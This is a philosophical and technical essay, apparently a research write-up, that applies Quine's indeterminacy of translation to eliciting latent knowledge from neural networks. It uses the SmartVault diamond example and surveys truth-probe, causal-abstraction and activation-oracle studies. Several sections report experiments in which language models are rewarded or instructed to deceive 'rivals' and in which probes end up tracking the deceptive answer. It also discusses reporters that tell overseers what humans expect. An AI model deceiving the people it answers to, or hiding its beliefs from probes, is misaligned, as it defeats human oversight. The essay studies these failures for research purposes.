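If only one theory is true, its truth depends on something beyond all possible observation, which conflicts with Quine's empiricism. If both are true, they describe the same world, and Quine can no longer distinguish underdetermination in physics from indeterminacy in translation.

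Quine called the first answer "sectarian" and the second "ecumenical". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy confirms that he went back and forth, and that in a late piece he said he had settled on the sectarian answer. It adds that he could waver safely because both answers count our own theory as true and differ only about the rival theory. Quine can therefore keep his belief in the truth of physics under either answer, but Gibson's objection is about the contrast between physics and translation.

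The ecumenical answer also requires the rival theory to change its meaning. If the two theories make conflicting claims about electrons, someone can treat "electron" in the rival as a different word with the same spelling. This removes the contradiction, so both theories can be true. Moore accepts this move but points out that the rival is still false as originally understood.

On the ecumenical view, choosing the simpler of two complete physical theories is as much a matter of convenience as choosing a translation manual. On the sectarian view, choosing the wrong theory is a real mistake, even if no observation could reveal it. A defender of meaning might then ask why linguists can't also adopt one manual and call it true.

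*Word and Object* offers a partial answer. Physicists always work within some theory, so judging truth from inside it causes little trouble. But people often wonder what a foreigner means before they have adopted any translation manual, and different manuals then give them different answers. This contrast depends on current practice. A laboratory could also give its researchers a fixed standard by requiring them all to use one translation scheme, but that rule would not show that the scheme was correct.

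### Applying the argument to a network

Someone who studies a neural network also starts without a dictionary, and in one way has less evidence than the linguist. A video predictor doesn't answer questions, so it gives no sign of assent. Even with human speakers, Quine admits that identifying assent requires a small analytical hypothesis, and George argues that Quine fails to define assent in publicly observable terms.

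Attaching a reporter doesn't solve this problem, because the reporter's answers are also a translation. Quine considered a similar case, a bilingual speaker whose nerves store a private way of matching two languages. He replied that another bilingual could speak both languages the same way but match them differently. The direct translator and the human simulator likewise read the same predictor and give the same answers to the labelled questions, but match its variables to English differently.

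In other ways, the investigator has far more evidence than the linguist. She can read every weight and activation, run the predictor on any input, and change an internal variable to see what happens, so she has no reason to accept the premise that only speech dispositions matter. In another 1970 discussion, Quine asked what evidence could show which of two sets of grammatical rules guides a speaker if both allow the same sentences. He thought the idea of implicit guidance needed an explicit method. With a network, the investigator can look for the intermediate steps each set of rules would require, alter one, and check whether the output changes as expected. More than one set of rules may pass this test.

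Another of Quine's arguments applies even with full access. Grigoriev traces it to Charles Peirce, who held that a sentence's meaning depends on what would count as evidence for its truth, and Pierre Duhem, who held that most theoretical sentences can be tested only together with others. Quine combined these ideas and concluded that the translation of theoretical sentences is indeterminate.

The variables of a predictor can depend on one another in a similar way. In the three-bit example, V (the video shows a diamond) equals D (the diamond is there) OR S (the film is playing). If D = 0, the video shows a diamond only if S = 1, so even an investigator who knows all the weights cannot predict from D = 0 alone whether the video will show one.

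Stimulus meaning, the most secure part of Quine's method, favours the human simulator here. A viewer assents to "Diamond?" whenever the video shows a diamond, and this pattern matches V, which translation B uses. Translation A uses D, so choosing it requires a reason beyond a match with the viewer's stimulations.

### Counting the rival manuals

Quine couldn't write out two complete manuals for a human language, but the three-bit predictor is small enough that we can list every manual for it. A manual specifies whether the sentences "The diamond is there" and "The film is playing" are true in each of the four possible states. It must also agree with the video, so at least one sentence must be true if the video shows a diamond, and both must be false if it doesn't.

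The state with D = 0 and S = 0 allows only one description. Each of the other three states allows three: the diamond alone, the film alone, or both. So there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 manuals. One of them exchanges "diamond" and "film" throughout. Changing D or S and watching V doesn't rule that manual out, because setting either variable to 1 makes V equal 1.

Facts about the scenes reduce the number:

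1. In ordinary scenes with the diamond in place, people know that no film is playing. This fixes the description of the state D = 1, S = 0 and leaves 9 manuals.
2. Someone can stage a scene with both the diamond and the film present. This fixes the description of D = 1, S = 1 and leaves 3.
3. In the theft scene, suppose people can tell from the list of actions that the film is playing. This rules out the description "diamond alone" and leaves 2.

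The remaining manuals contain translations A and B.

| D | S | Manual with translation A | Manual with translation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no diamond, no film | no diamond, no film |
| 1 | 0 | diamond, no film | diamond, no film |
| 1 | 1 | diamond and film | diamond and film |
| 0 | 1 | **film, no diamond** | **diamond and film** |

The manual with translation B describes the last two states identically, although D differs between them. If a manual must describe different states differently, only the manual with translation A remains. This requirement doesn't refer to the length of either translation, so it rules out translation B without a simplicity prior.

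Quine might say that the translator imposes this requirement too. He observed that translators value structural parallels between a sentence and its translation, and that those parallels depend partly on how the translators have divided the language into words. But D = 0 and D = 1 are physically different states inside the predictor, however people describe them. According to Grigoriev, Quine would probably have accepted talk of meanings if someone had shown that every difference in meaning corresponds to an independently verifiable difference. The predictor provides a verifiable difference, but a supporter of translation B can agree that D changes and still deny that D is the predictor's version of "the diamond is there".

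The requirement is also too strong for a large predictor. People have no words for most of what it might track, such as the position of every air molecule. Any usable translation will give many different states the same description, so a defender of translation A has to explain why the diamond's presence must be among the distinctions it keeps.

### What a defender has to show

Someone who thinks there is a fact of the matter about which translation is correct needs a physical or computational relation that connects the predictor's version of "the diamond is there" to D and not to V. They must be able to describe that relation without relying on a translation already chosen. Moore mentions two kinds of facts that might supply such a relation for human language: facts about the nervous system and facts about causal relations between words and what they denote. In the three-bit example, the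 defender of a correct translation can point to how well D matches the diamond. In a larger predictor, D might also affect later footage.

The three-bit predictor has no later footage. When S = 1, changing D has no effect on V, so the defender can't say that the predictor uses D to improve its forecast in the disputed case. The argument for translation A then depends entirely on how well D matches the world.

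The defender also needs a reason to think the chosen relation is what makes a claim about belief correct. An opponent could accept every fact about D and V but prefer a relation that favours V, such as a match with what viewers would say. Reading more weights won't settle this disagreement, because both sides already accept the same description of the network. Philosophers including David Lewis and Hilary Putnam discuss whether simplicity or naturalness helps determine which relation is right.

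How much indeterminacy there is may depend on the subject. Quine says that readers who think observation underdetermines only highly theoretical physics need to accept indeterminate translation only for highly theoretical sentences. He thought that both underdetermination and indeterminacy extend to ordinary objects. Readers who disagree with him about ordinary objects could accept that a predictor's unfamiliar theory of society has no uniquely correct translation, but still think that its information about a diamond has one.

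The SmartVault also differs from Quine's examples because a mistaken translation can have consequences. Quine argues that translations beyond the reach of evidence can never lead to a mishap, so their success in use doesn't show that they are correct. But an owner who relies on translation B may open the vault and find the diamond gone. That would show that the reporter's answer about the room was false, though it wouldn't prove that the predictor believed the diamond was gone. An engineer who cares only about the room can leave the question of belief open and look for translations that give true answers. For this purpose, a simplicity prior is useful only if simpler translations are more likely to give true answers in the cases that people can't check.

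## Simplicity as evidence about what the network computes

Quine sometimes based the preference for simple translations on a fact about speakers, who must have been able to learn their language. Networks learn too, and researchers can measure what training tends to produce. If it tends to produce variables that are simple to read, the simplicity of a translation is evidence about the network. An investigator who then prefers the simpler of two tied translations is making a guess about the network that could be right or wrong.

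### A Bayesian argument

Let U be the hypothesis that the network computes the variable that a translation reads, and that its later layers use this variable. Let F be the finding that the translation is short and fits every label. Bayes' rule gives

P(U | F) / P(not U | F) = [P(F | U) / P(F | not U)] × [P(U) / P(not U)]

As an invented example, suppose half of the variables a network uses have a short translation that fits the labels, but only one in a thousand other candidates does. Finding F then multiplies the odds of U by 0.5 / 0.001 = 500, so odds of 100 to 1 against U become 5 to 1 in favour.

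A counting argument shows why a short translation rarely fits by luck. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of at most k bits. If n yes-or-no labels are like fair coin flips, unrelated to the network's variables, any one program matches them all with probability 2^−n. The chance that at least one such program matches is therefore below 2^(k+1−n). With 1,000 labels and programs of up to 300 bits, this chance is below 2^−699. With programs of up to 1,200 bits, the bound is greater than 1, so a fit provides no evidence about what the network computes.

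The whole case for a simplicity prior has four steps, and each depends on an empirical premise:

1. Training favours simple functions. *Empirical premise:* this preference extends to the variables inside the network, not just to its outputs.
2. Later layers can use a variable only if it is cheap for them to read. *Empirical premise:* what is cheap for a layer to read is also short in the investigator's language.
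3. A short translation that fits is therefore probably reading a variable the network uses. *Empirical premise:* nothing else in the network matches the labels equally well.
4. A simple translation that works in the checked cases will also work in the unchecked ones. *Empirical premise:* the network treats both kinds of case in the same way.

### What training favours

The best evidence for the first step comes from Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They studied networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no output. With 128 possible inputs, there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. They gave a ten-layer network random settings 100 million times and counted how often each function appeared. Simple functions appeared far more often than complex ones. A function's probability fell roughly as 2^−K, where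 K is an estimate of its description length based on a compression algorithm. In this setting, a simplicity prior describes a measured frequency, regardless of what the investigator finds convenient.

The strength of the preference matters because the number of functions grows with complexity K, roughly as 2^K. A preference of 2^−K cancels this growth, so a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference by starting from larger random weights. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more probable than the average function, but that was too little to offset the growth in the number of functions.

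They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly. When the target function was simple, the network with the stronger preference made far fewer errors on the test half, while a learner that chose at random among the fitting functions did no better than chance. Gradient descent found functions at roughly the rates that Bayes' rule predicts from the measured prior. Experiments on two standard image datasets showed a similar pattern.

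These results concern the function from a network's inputs to its outputs. The three predictors in the recoding example store different variables but compute the same function, so a preference for simple functions can't explain why training would produce one instead of another. Supporters of the first step have to assume that a network with simple behaviour also has simple parts.

The results apply more directly to a reporter, which is itself a network trained to fit labels. The function that the strongly biased network found most often was typically simpler than the target. If the direct translator is the target, a reporter with this bias may therefore learn a simpler function that fits the labels equally well. The bias also stopped helping when the target was very complex, which is the situation that Christiano and colleagues feared for translators of powerful predictors.

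### What later layers can read

A layer of a network typically begins by taking weighted sums of the numbers in the layer before it. If a variable is a weighted sum of those numbers, the next layer can read it in one step. If reading it takes a long calculation, the network must first use several of its limited number of layers to do that calculation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, note that neuroscientists reason the same way about brains. If a linear map can extract some information, other parts of the system can probably extract it easily too.

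This gives translation A some support in the three-bit example. In ordinary scenes, the predictor needs D (the diamond is there) to forecast the video, so D must be easy to read. If the predictor keeps D in the same place when the screen is up, an investigator can read it there too, even though D no longer affects the picture.

Networks sometimes use information that they do not store linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and stored them non-linearly, with a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size. They knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causally important variable non-linearly. But most of the studies they cite looked only for linear structure, so the lack of known examples is weaker evidence for linear storage than it seems.

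### Maps that match any algorithm to any network

Researchers in causal abstraction test a translation by changing the network's activations as well as observing them. They propose an algorithm with named intermediate steps and an alignment map that matches the activations to those steps. They then run the network on one input, replace the activations for one step with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In the three-bit example, they might start with a scene that has neither diamond nor film, insert the value of D from a scene with a diamond, and see whether the predictor now forecasts a diamond. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of these replacements that give the predicted output.

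Most researchers allow only linear alignment maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
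- In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and its layers suitably ordered, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The assumptions suggest why this works. Since the activations identify the input, a map can assign them whatever value the algorithm computes for that input. Since every output can be produced by some activations, the map can also turn any replacement value into activations that produce the output the algorithm requires. The theorem covers only replacement values that actual inputs can produce, which are the ones researchers normally use.

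This result helps Quine's side because it shows that altering a network's internal variables doesn't single out an algorithm unless the investigator also limits the maps. But it doesn't show that two *simple* maps will support rival algorithms. Someone who treats simplicity as evidence can accept the theorem and reply that it shows why the limit is necessary.

Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily such maps can be learned. They gave Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model had to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate step, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. With a non-linear alignment map, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% even in untrained models with random weights. The algorithm could also be matched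 to the two smallest models, which never learned the task, though less well after training than before it.

Random models don't solve the task, so the experiment extends the problem to cases the theorem doesn't cover. The most natural explanation is that the map performs the computation that the network can't. A sufficiently complex map fits whether or not the network uses the algorithm, so P(F | U) and P(F | not U) are both close to 1, and the fit barely changes the odds that the network uses the algorithm.

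The results over the course of training favour the other side. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfectly accurate at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. A linear map came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. A good linear fit is much more likely in a model that has learned the task than in a random one, so it is evidence of learning, unlike a good eight-layer fit.

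Sutter and colleagues feel inclined to conclude from this pattern that the model stores the information linearly, but say they can't justify this formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may contribute some of the computation.

A smaller experiment shows how much depends on the permitted maps. A three-layer network had to judge whether two pairs of objects were both matched or both mismatched. With linear maps, the accuracy for an algorithm that first compares the objects within each pair fell sharply in the third layer, as if the network no longer kept those comparisons there. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer and exceeded 80% even in a random network. So two investigators with different standards of simplicity could disagree about which layers contain a variable, as well as about what it means.

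### Choosing the mapping that predicts

When Sutter and colleagues trained a map for a language model on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues base their answer to the theorem on this kind of failure.

They accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some permitted map connects the two, and they are willing to permit any map. Such a map gives an investigator control over the network because it specifies which changes to the activations will produce which effects. But they hold that a claim of this kind can be true without being a good explanation. People usually want to predict what a network will do with new inputs or after further training, often on a task that nobody has defined exactly, rather than explain one fixed network on a fixed list of inputs.

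Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a child who learns to judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, as when both pairs match. If she does this by comparing the two items in each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, she has no general concept of sameness, only something that works for faces. Similarly, an alignment map that uses the variables the network relies on should keep working when the inputs change, while a contrived map probably won't.

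Geiger and colleagues also give a reason to expect the successful map to be simple. Brains and artificial networks both seem to generalize by compressing what they learn, and people look for short, general algorithms when they explain behaviour, so the algorithms that networks learn and the ones that people propose may converge. As evidence that simple maps can work, they cite a study in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how language models would handle variants of a task, such as the same price question in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

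Part of their case against the theorem is overstated. They say that Sutter and colleagues couldn't learn the necessary maps even with large reversible networks. That is true of only one of the algorithms for the pairs task, the one in which the network supposedly copies the first object. Accuracy there stayed near 50%. The other maps were easy enough to learn, but they couldn't handle unfamiliar names.

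On this account, the right mapping depends on what people want to explain, and Geiger and colleagues expect it to differ between brains and machines and between tasks. Once investigators have decided to predict the network's behaviour, however, they can test which mapping predicts it best, and they may find that the one they preferred is worse. The account therefore differs from Quine's view that translators choose for their own convenience, though the two sound similar.

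Investigators can use this test even when nobody can see the diamond, because it concerns what the predictor forecasts. In the earlier scene, the screen rips in minute 9. An investigator who reads D in minute 2, just after the theft, can predict that the predictor will forecast an empty pedestal, but reading only V (the video shows a diamond) isn't enough to predict this. A good explanation of this predictor must therefore include D. The test doesn't settle whether "the diamond is there" should translate to D.

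### Probes for truth

Language models allow a more direct test of simplicity priors. A truth probe is a very simple reporter, a small and usually linear model that classifies statements as true or false from a language model's activations. If simple translations find what the network represents as true, a probe trained on easy statements should also work on harder ones.

An early method by Burns and colleagues, described in *Discovering latent knowledge in language models without supervision* (2022), uses no labels. It looks for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. In the three-bit example, this condition is not enough to distinguish D from V, because both give opposite answers to "the diamond is there" and "the diamond is not there". Farquhar and colleagues, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023),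 found that the method can pick out any sufficiently prominent feature, whether or not it is related to knowledge.

A penalty on a probe's weights has a similar weakness. Suppose D and V are both easy to read, but in ordinary scenes a change in D moves the activations by 2 units in one direction, while a change in V moves them by 10 units in a perpendicular direction. A linear probe with weights w₁ and w₂ must raise its score from 0 to 1 when the diamond appears:

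2w₁ + 10w₂ = 1

The weights with the smallest sum of squares are w₁ = 2/104 and w₂ = 10/104. In the theft scene, where D = 0 and V = 1, the score is 10 × 10/104 ≈ 0.96, so the probe outputs "yes". If the two sizes were reversed, the score would be 0.04 and it would output "no". The penalty makes the probe rely mostly on the more prominent variable. Prominence is a fact about the network, but the more prominent variable may not be the one that matches the truth.

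In *Eliciting latent knowledge from quirky language models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors in contexts that contained a marker, so that the truth and the model's output would differ. Simple probes of the middle layers usually matched the correct answer rather than the output. This is some of the best early evidence for the optimistic view, because the probes could have matched the errors instead.

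Later findings differ on how far truth probes generalize. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that, in capable models, probes trained only on simple statements also worked on logical combinations of statements and on question answering. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a separate probe for each task and found that most pointed in nearly unrelated directions and failed on other tasks. Both studies used linear probes, so a translation can be linear and still not extend to new cases.

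Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, offer a way to reconcile these results by proposing that a model contains some directions that track truth across many subjects and others that track it only within one. They trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each on one of five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the ranking is reversed. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of truth and transferred well to the other four.

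The same probes scored only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to please a user or when the prompt asked it to play a dishonest person. In the role-play case, the user expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies. The role-play score fits neither a probe that tracks only truth, which should score close to 0 on these labels, nor one that tracks only the user's expectation, which should score close to 1.

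A probe trained on all the data together did well everywhere, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence of a general truth direction. But to succeed on the role-play data, the probe had to classify true statements as lies, so there it tracks something closer to what the user expects than to what is true. A single direction that covers every case may be a simple translation of some concept other than truth.

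Experiments by Ying and colleagues also cast doubt on the link between how simple an account is and whether the model uses it. Changing the model's activations along directions specific to one subject made it more confident in correct answers, while changing them along the general direction made it slightly worse. A single direction shared by all subjects is the simpler account of truth in the model, but the subject-specific directions had more influence on its answers.

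### A controlled tie

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes an experiment that closely resembles the tie between A and B. A prompt gives a language model a secret bit, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are therefore always the same with allies and always opposite with rivals. A probe trained on conversations with allies receives the same labels whether it is meant to find the truth or the prescribed answer. If its AUROC with rivals is *a* for truth, it is 1 − *a* for the prescribed answer.

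To study what probes measure, Jayabahu used linear probes with a penalty on squared weights. The design also tests a simplicity prior, because more than one solution fits the labels equally well and the penalty helps determine which one the probe reaches. The table gives the final-layer AUROC for truth and its rivals.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies only | Probe trained on allies and rivals |
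|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive rivals | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded but gives rivals one fixed answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

In the first three rows, the probe trained on allies almost always ranked the true bit backwards, as it would if it had found the prescribed answer. The model still represented the truth, though those scores alone don't show it. The last column shows that another linear probe could recover the true bit. But this second probe had about twice as many examples and needed correctly labelled cases of deception, which are like the scene the SmartVault's owners can't label, with the screen up and the diamond gone.

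The outcome also depended on the layer. In the models that Jayabahu plotted layer by layer, every ally-trained probe that ended up reversed had ranked the truth perfectly at some earlier layer. This agrees with what Mallen and colleagues found in middle layers. It also makes sense if variables are easiest to read where the network is about to use them, since the last layers have to produce the answer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a comparable change with depth. Probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4, but they classified negated statements the wrong way round between layers 4 and 10 and correctly by the middle layers.

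An investigator could therefore reasonably look for truth in the middle layers and ignore the final ones, but the evidence for doing so comes from experiments in which researchers already had the true labels. The weight penalty gives no reason to prefer one layer's result over another's.

In a further test, Jayabahu took two linear probes for the same Llama model, one from a standard prompt and the other from a variant of it. The two translations had the same form, and on the variant both classified every ally case correctly. But they gave nearly opposite answers on rival cases, where one scored 0.986 for truth and the other 0.080.

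The secret-bit game is easier than the problem it represents because the prompt states the bit, and a probe may only find a copy of it. Jayabahu made another version in which the model must work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In an instructed Gemma model, a probe trained on both allies and rivals stayed at chance until layer 16 and became perfect in later layers, which suggests that it had found the result of a computation. But no model in this version deceived rivals reliably, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model both infers the truth and consistently hides it.

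Hypothesis U requires the network to use the variable, and a linear probe with perfect accuracy doesn't establish that. When Jayabahu added the truth direction to the activations of the Gemma model that always deceived rivals, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. In an instructed model, the direction from the ally-trained probe changed behaviour more than the better truth direction did. However, adding the same amount in every case can't fully separate use of the truth from a general push towards one answer.

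### Reporters that answer in words

Researchers have also begun to train reporters much like the ones Christiano and colleagues imagined. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Each oracle is a copy of the model it examines, with a small set of additional trained parameters. The training set had about a million examples, and training the oracle for an eight-billion-parameter model took only 10 hours on a single high-end processor, or the equivalent.

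This design has a shortcut that resembles human simulation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from the text alone. The human simulator does the same with the predicted video. The shortcut may require little new learning, because a copy of a language model can already answer questions about text. If so, a penalty on changes to the original model could favour it. The proposed remedies include better training conversations and activations from several layers and positions, but the paper says they will probably solve only part of the problem.

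A reporter can also fail in the opposite way, by not expressing information that the activations contain. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what the activations represent from what an oracle can put into words, and studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. A "no" from such a reporter doesn't show that the network lacks the variable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that these reporters answer in plain text without indicating how certain they are, and often answer even when their confidence is low.

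### When two real variables compete

The main objection to treating simplicity as evidence grants most of the Bayesian argument. Suppose a short translation really has found a variable that the network computes and uses. The investigator still has to show that this is the variable her concept refers to:

P(translation correct) = P(variable is real) × P(concept refers to it, given that it is real)

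Simplicity may raise the first factor. It says nothing obvious about the second, and two competing variables can both be real.

Suppose a guard watches the SmartVault's camera feed and sounds an alarm if he thinks the diamond is gone. To forecast what a second camera in the corridor will show, the predictor has to compute the guard's belief, G. In ordinary scenes the guard is right, so G equals D.

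| | D (diamond present) | G (guard believes it is present) |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the training labels | yes | yes |
| Steps needed to read it | one | one |
| What it helps to forecast | the pedestal after the screen rips | whether the guard sounds the alarm |
| Value after a theft behind the screen | 0 | 1 |

A reporter that reads G is a human simulator, but it needs no separate model of human reasoning because the predictor has already computed the guard's belief. Changing G changes the forecast, and the mapping to G will keep predicting the guard's behaviour in new scenes. The mapping to G therefore passes the tests for simplicity, use and generalization as well as the mapping to D does, so the premise that nothing else in the network matches the labels equally well is false here.

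Standard accounts of representation don't settle the matter either. According to Geiger and colleagues, an internal state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. D meets all three criteria for "the diamond is there". So does G, since it usually matches whether the diamond is there, affects the forecast, and is wrong after the theft. A defender of D will say that G represents the guard's belief and is perfectly accurate about that. But Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that to call any state mistaken, people must already prefer one description of the system over others, sometimes a less accurate one. The defender has to justify that preference without assuming which translation is correct.

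The objection is weaker for a predictor that has little reason to model people. A human simulator must then supply its own account of what a person would believe, so D may well be the only simple candidate. The objection is stronger for language models, because they are first trained to predict text that people wrote, which is close to predicting what people would say about a subject. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* warns that truth probes probably capture an overlap between fact and widely accepted belief. A probe's success on ordinary questions can't show which of the two it tracks, because people are mostly right about those questions.

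Even so, a simplicity prior could supply most of the information needed for translation. Picking one candidate out of a million takes about 20 bits. If a preference for simple, useful variables leaves only D and G, it supplies 19 of them. More labels from ordinary scenes won't provide the remaining bit, which determines whether the owner learns of the theft.

An investigator who finds both variables may not need to decide what either one means. She can follow Christiano and colleagues' advice and reject an action if either variable indicates a theft. Jayabahu's results suggest that this could work in some models, since a linear probe could find the true bit even where another followed the prescribed answer. But she has to know to look for a second variable. If her first probe finds G, it will match every label she has, so its score will give her no reason to keep searching.

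## Simplicity as part of what makes a translation correct

An investigator who treats simplicity as evidence assumes that some other property makes a translation correct, and that simple translations tend to have it. Quine denied that anything makes a translation correct. On a third view, being the simplest translation that fits well is part of what makes a translation correct. People can still get a translation wrong on this view, but simplicity isn't evidence of some further fact about which translation is right.

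A line of best fit works the same way. It is defined as the line with the smallest total squared error, so a student who draws a different line has made a mistake. Having the smallest error is what makes a line the line of best fit, rather than evidence that it is.

Philosophers developed this view partly to answer Hilary Putnam, who argued that almost any set of sentences is true under some interpretation of its words.

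### Putnam's argument

Putnam argued against a natural account of why "London" refers to London and not to Sydney. On this account, we take the sentences that people accept and find an interpretation, an assignment of objects and properties to words, that makes those sentences true. Each word refers to whatever the interpretation assigns to it. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, calls theories of this kind interpretationist.

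One of Putnam's arguments swaps what two names refer to, so that "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal and "Taj Mahal" refers to Billy. "Runs" then applies to the Taj Mahal exactly when Billy runs, and every other predicate changes in the same way. "Billy runs" is true under the new interpretation whenever it was true under the old one. Like Quine's systematic substitution, the swap changes no sentence from true to false, so it would never mislead the SmartVault's owners.

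An argument in Putnam's "Models and Reality" (1980) matters more to them, because it holds only the accepted sentences fixed. It relies on a result that the logician Leon Henkin proved for first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". Every consistent set of sentences has a model, which is a collection of objects and an interpretation that together make all the sentences true. Williams demonstrates the construction with two sentences, "Something is a dog" and "Something is not a dog":

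1. Name an example for each sentence. Fido is a dog, and Betsy is not.
2. Extend the set until it contains every sentence or its negation. Where the set leaves a question open, choose either answer, as long as no contradiction follows.
3. Pick any two objects, such as the numbers 0 and 1. Let "Fido" refer to 0 and "Betsy" to 1, and let "dog" apply only to 0.

Both original sentences are now true, although the model contains no dogs.

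The problem for translation starts at the second step. The labels on ordinary scenes don't determine whether "the diamond is there" is true in the theft scene, where the screen is up and the diamond is gone. The construction works with either answer, so one model matches translation A and another matches translation B.

### A reporter that makes the teacher right

Training a reporter resembles searching for such a model. The labelers supply the accepted sentences, the predictor's internal variables are the objects, and the reporter is the interpretation. A reporter could predict what a person would answer and then reinterpret the variables so that this answer is true. Its answers would always be true under that interpretation, but they would give no information about how the predictor uses its variables.

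How easily a reporter can do this depends on which dictionaries it may use. Suppose a predictor has 1,000 yes-or-no variables that behave like independent coin flips across 20 labelled scenes. Any one variable matches all 20 labels with probability 2^−20, so the expected number of chance matches is 1,000 / 2^20, or about 0.001. The table compares this with two looser rules. The second allows the XOR of any group of variables, which equals 1 when an odd number of them equal 1.

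| What "the diamond is there" may stand for | Dictionaries available | Expected lucky fits |
|---|---|---|
| One variable, the same in every scene | 1,000 | about 0.001 |
| The XOR of any group of variables, the same in every scene | 2^1,000 | about 2^980 |
| One variable, chosen afresh in each scene | 1,000^20 | 500^20 |

A speed penalty might favor a reporter that builds one dictionary for a scene and reuses it for every question about that scene. It does much less to favor a reporter that keeps the same dictionary across scenes.

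So showing that a claim is true under some interpretation establishes very little unless something limits which interpretations are allowed. Sutter and colleagues' theorem leads to the same conclusion for alignment maps, even when researchers can alter the network. The dispute is about what the limit should be and what justifies it.

### Lewis on eligible meanings

In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) and "Putnam's Paradox" (1984), David Lewis proposed that naturalness limits what a word can mean. He thought that some properties are more natural than others, and that the more natural ones are more eligible to be a word's meaning. For example, being green is fairly natural, and much more so than being green until some date and blue afterwards.

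Williams shows how the proposal follows from Lewis's general account of good theories. The correct interpretation is the best theory of the accepted sentences, and a theory is better for being simple as well as true to the data. Lewis measures simplicity by the theory's length when written in terms of perfectly natural properties, the ones a finished physics would list. He explicitly treats a high ranking as what makes an interpretation correct, rather than as evidence that it is correct: "contenthood just consists in getting assigned by a high-scoring interpretation".

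Lewis treated laws of nature in the same way. Let T be a theory that correctly describes every particle, and let T′ be T plus a statement about what atoms do when they travel faster than light. No atom ever does, so the two theories fit all the facts equally well. T is shorter, so for Lewis the extra statement is not a law.

A theory's length depends on the vocabulary used to state it. Someone could define P as the property of being such that T′ is true, and then replace T′ with the sentence "Something is P". This is the same trick as designing a language so that a favoured reporter has a one-bit program. Lewis blocks it by requiring P to be defined in natural terms before anyone measures the length, and that definition is as long as T′ itself.

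Lewis's limit works well against swapped objects. If the ordinary meaning of "runs" takes n symbols to define, the obvious definition of the swapped meaning takes those n symbols and at least one more for the swap. Williams points out that this doesn't guarantee that the ordinary meaning is simpler, since some swapped meaning could have a shorter definition that nobody has found. In symmetrical cases, neither interpretation is simpler. For instance, exchanging i and −i in the complex numbers leaves all arithmetic unchanged.

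For a reporter, the natural properties might be the variables the predictor stores. Naming one of 1,000 variables takes about 10 bits and naming 500 of them takes about 5,000, so the limit rules out almost all of the 2^980 lucky dictionaries. The limit doesn't help choose between A and B when the predictor stores both D (the diamond is there) and V (the video shows a diamond), because each takes one name.

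If correctness means being the simplest translation that fits the labels, then translation B is correct for the predictor in the recoding example that stores V, S and E, because B is shorter than translation A for that predictor. Surprisingly, the reporter then makes no translation error when it outputs "yes" while the thief has the diamond.

A supporter can avoid this by requiring more than fit with the labels. If a translation has to match the diamond itself in every possible state, B fails. But it then fails because it is inaccurate, and simplicity only helps to choose among equally accurate translations.

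### "Just more theory"

Putnam's general answer to proposals like Lewis's was that they are just more theory. Suppose we add the sentence "Words refer to the most natural candidates" to the set that people accept. The words "refer" and "natural" also need an interpretation, and by the theorem, there is a deviant one that makes the new sentence true along with all the others.

Lewis answered that Putnam had misunderstood the constraint. It requires the interpretation to assign natural properties. It doesn't require people to accept a sentence about naturalness, or the interpretation to make such a sentence true. Similarly, a bridge meets a ten-tonne load requirement if it can carry ten tonnes, whether or not it has a sign stating its capacity.

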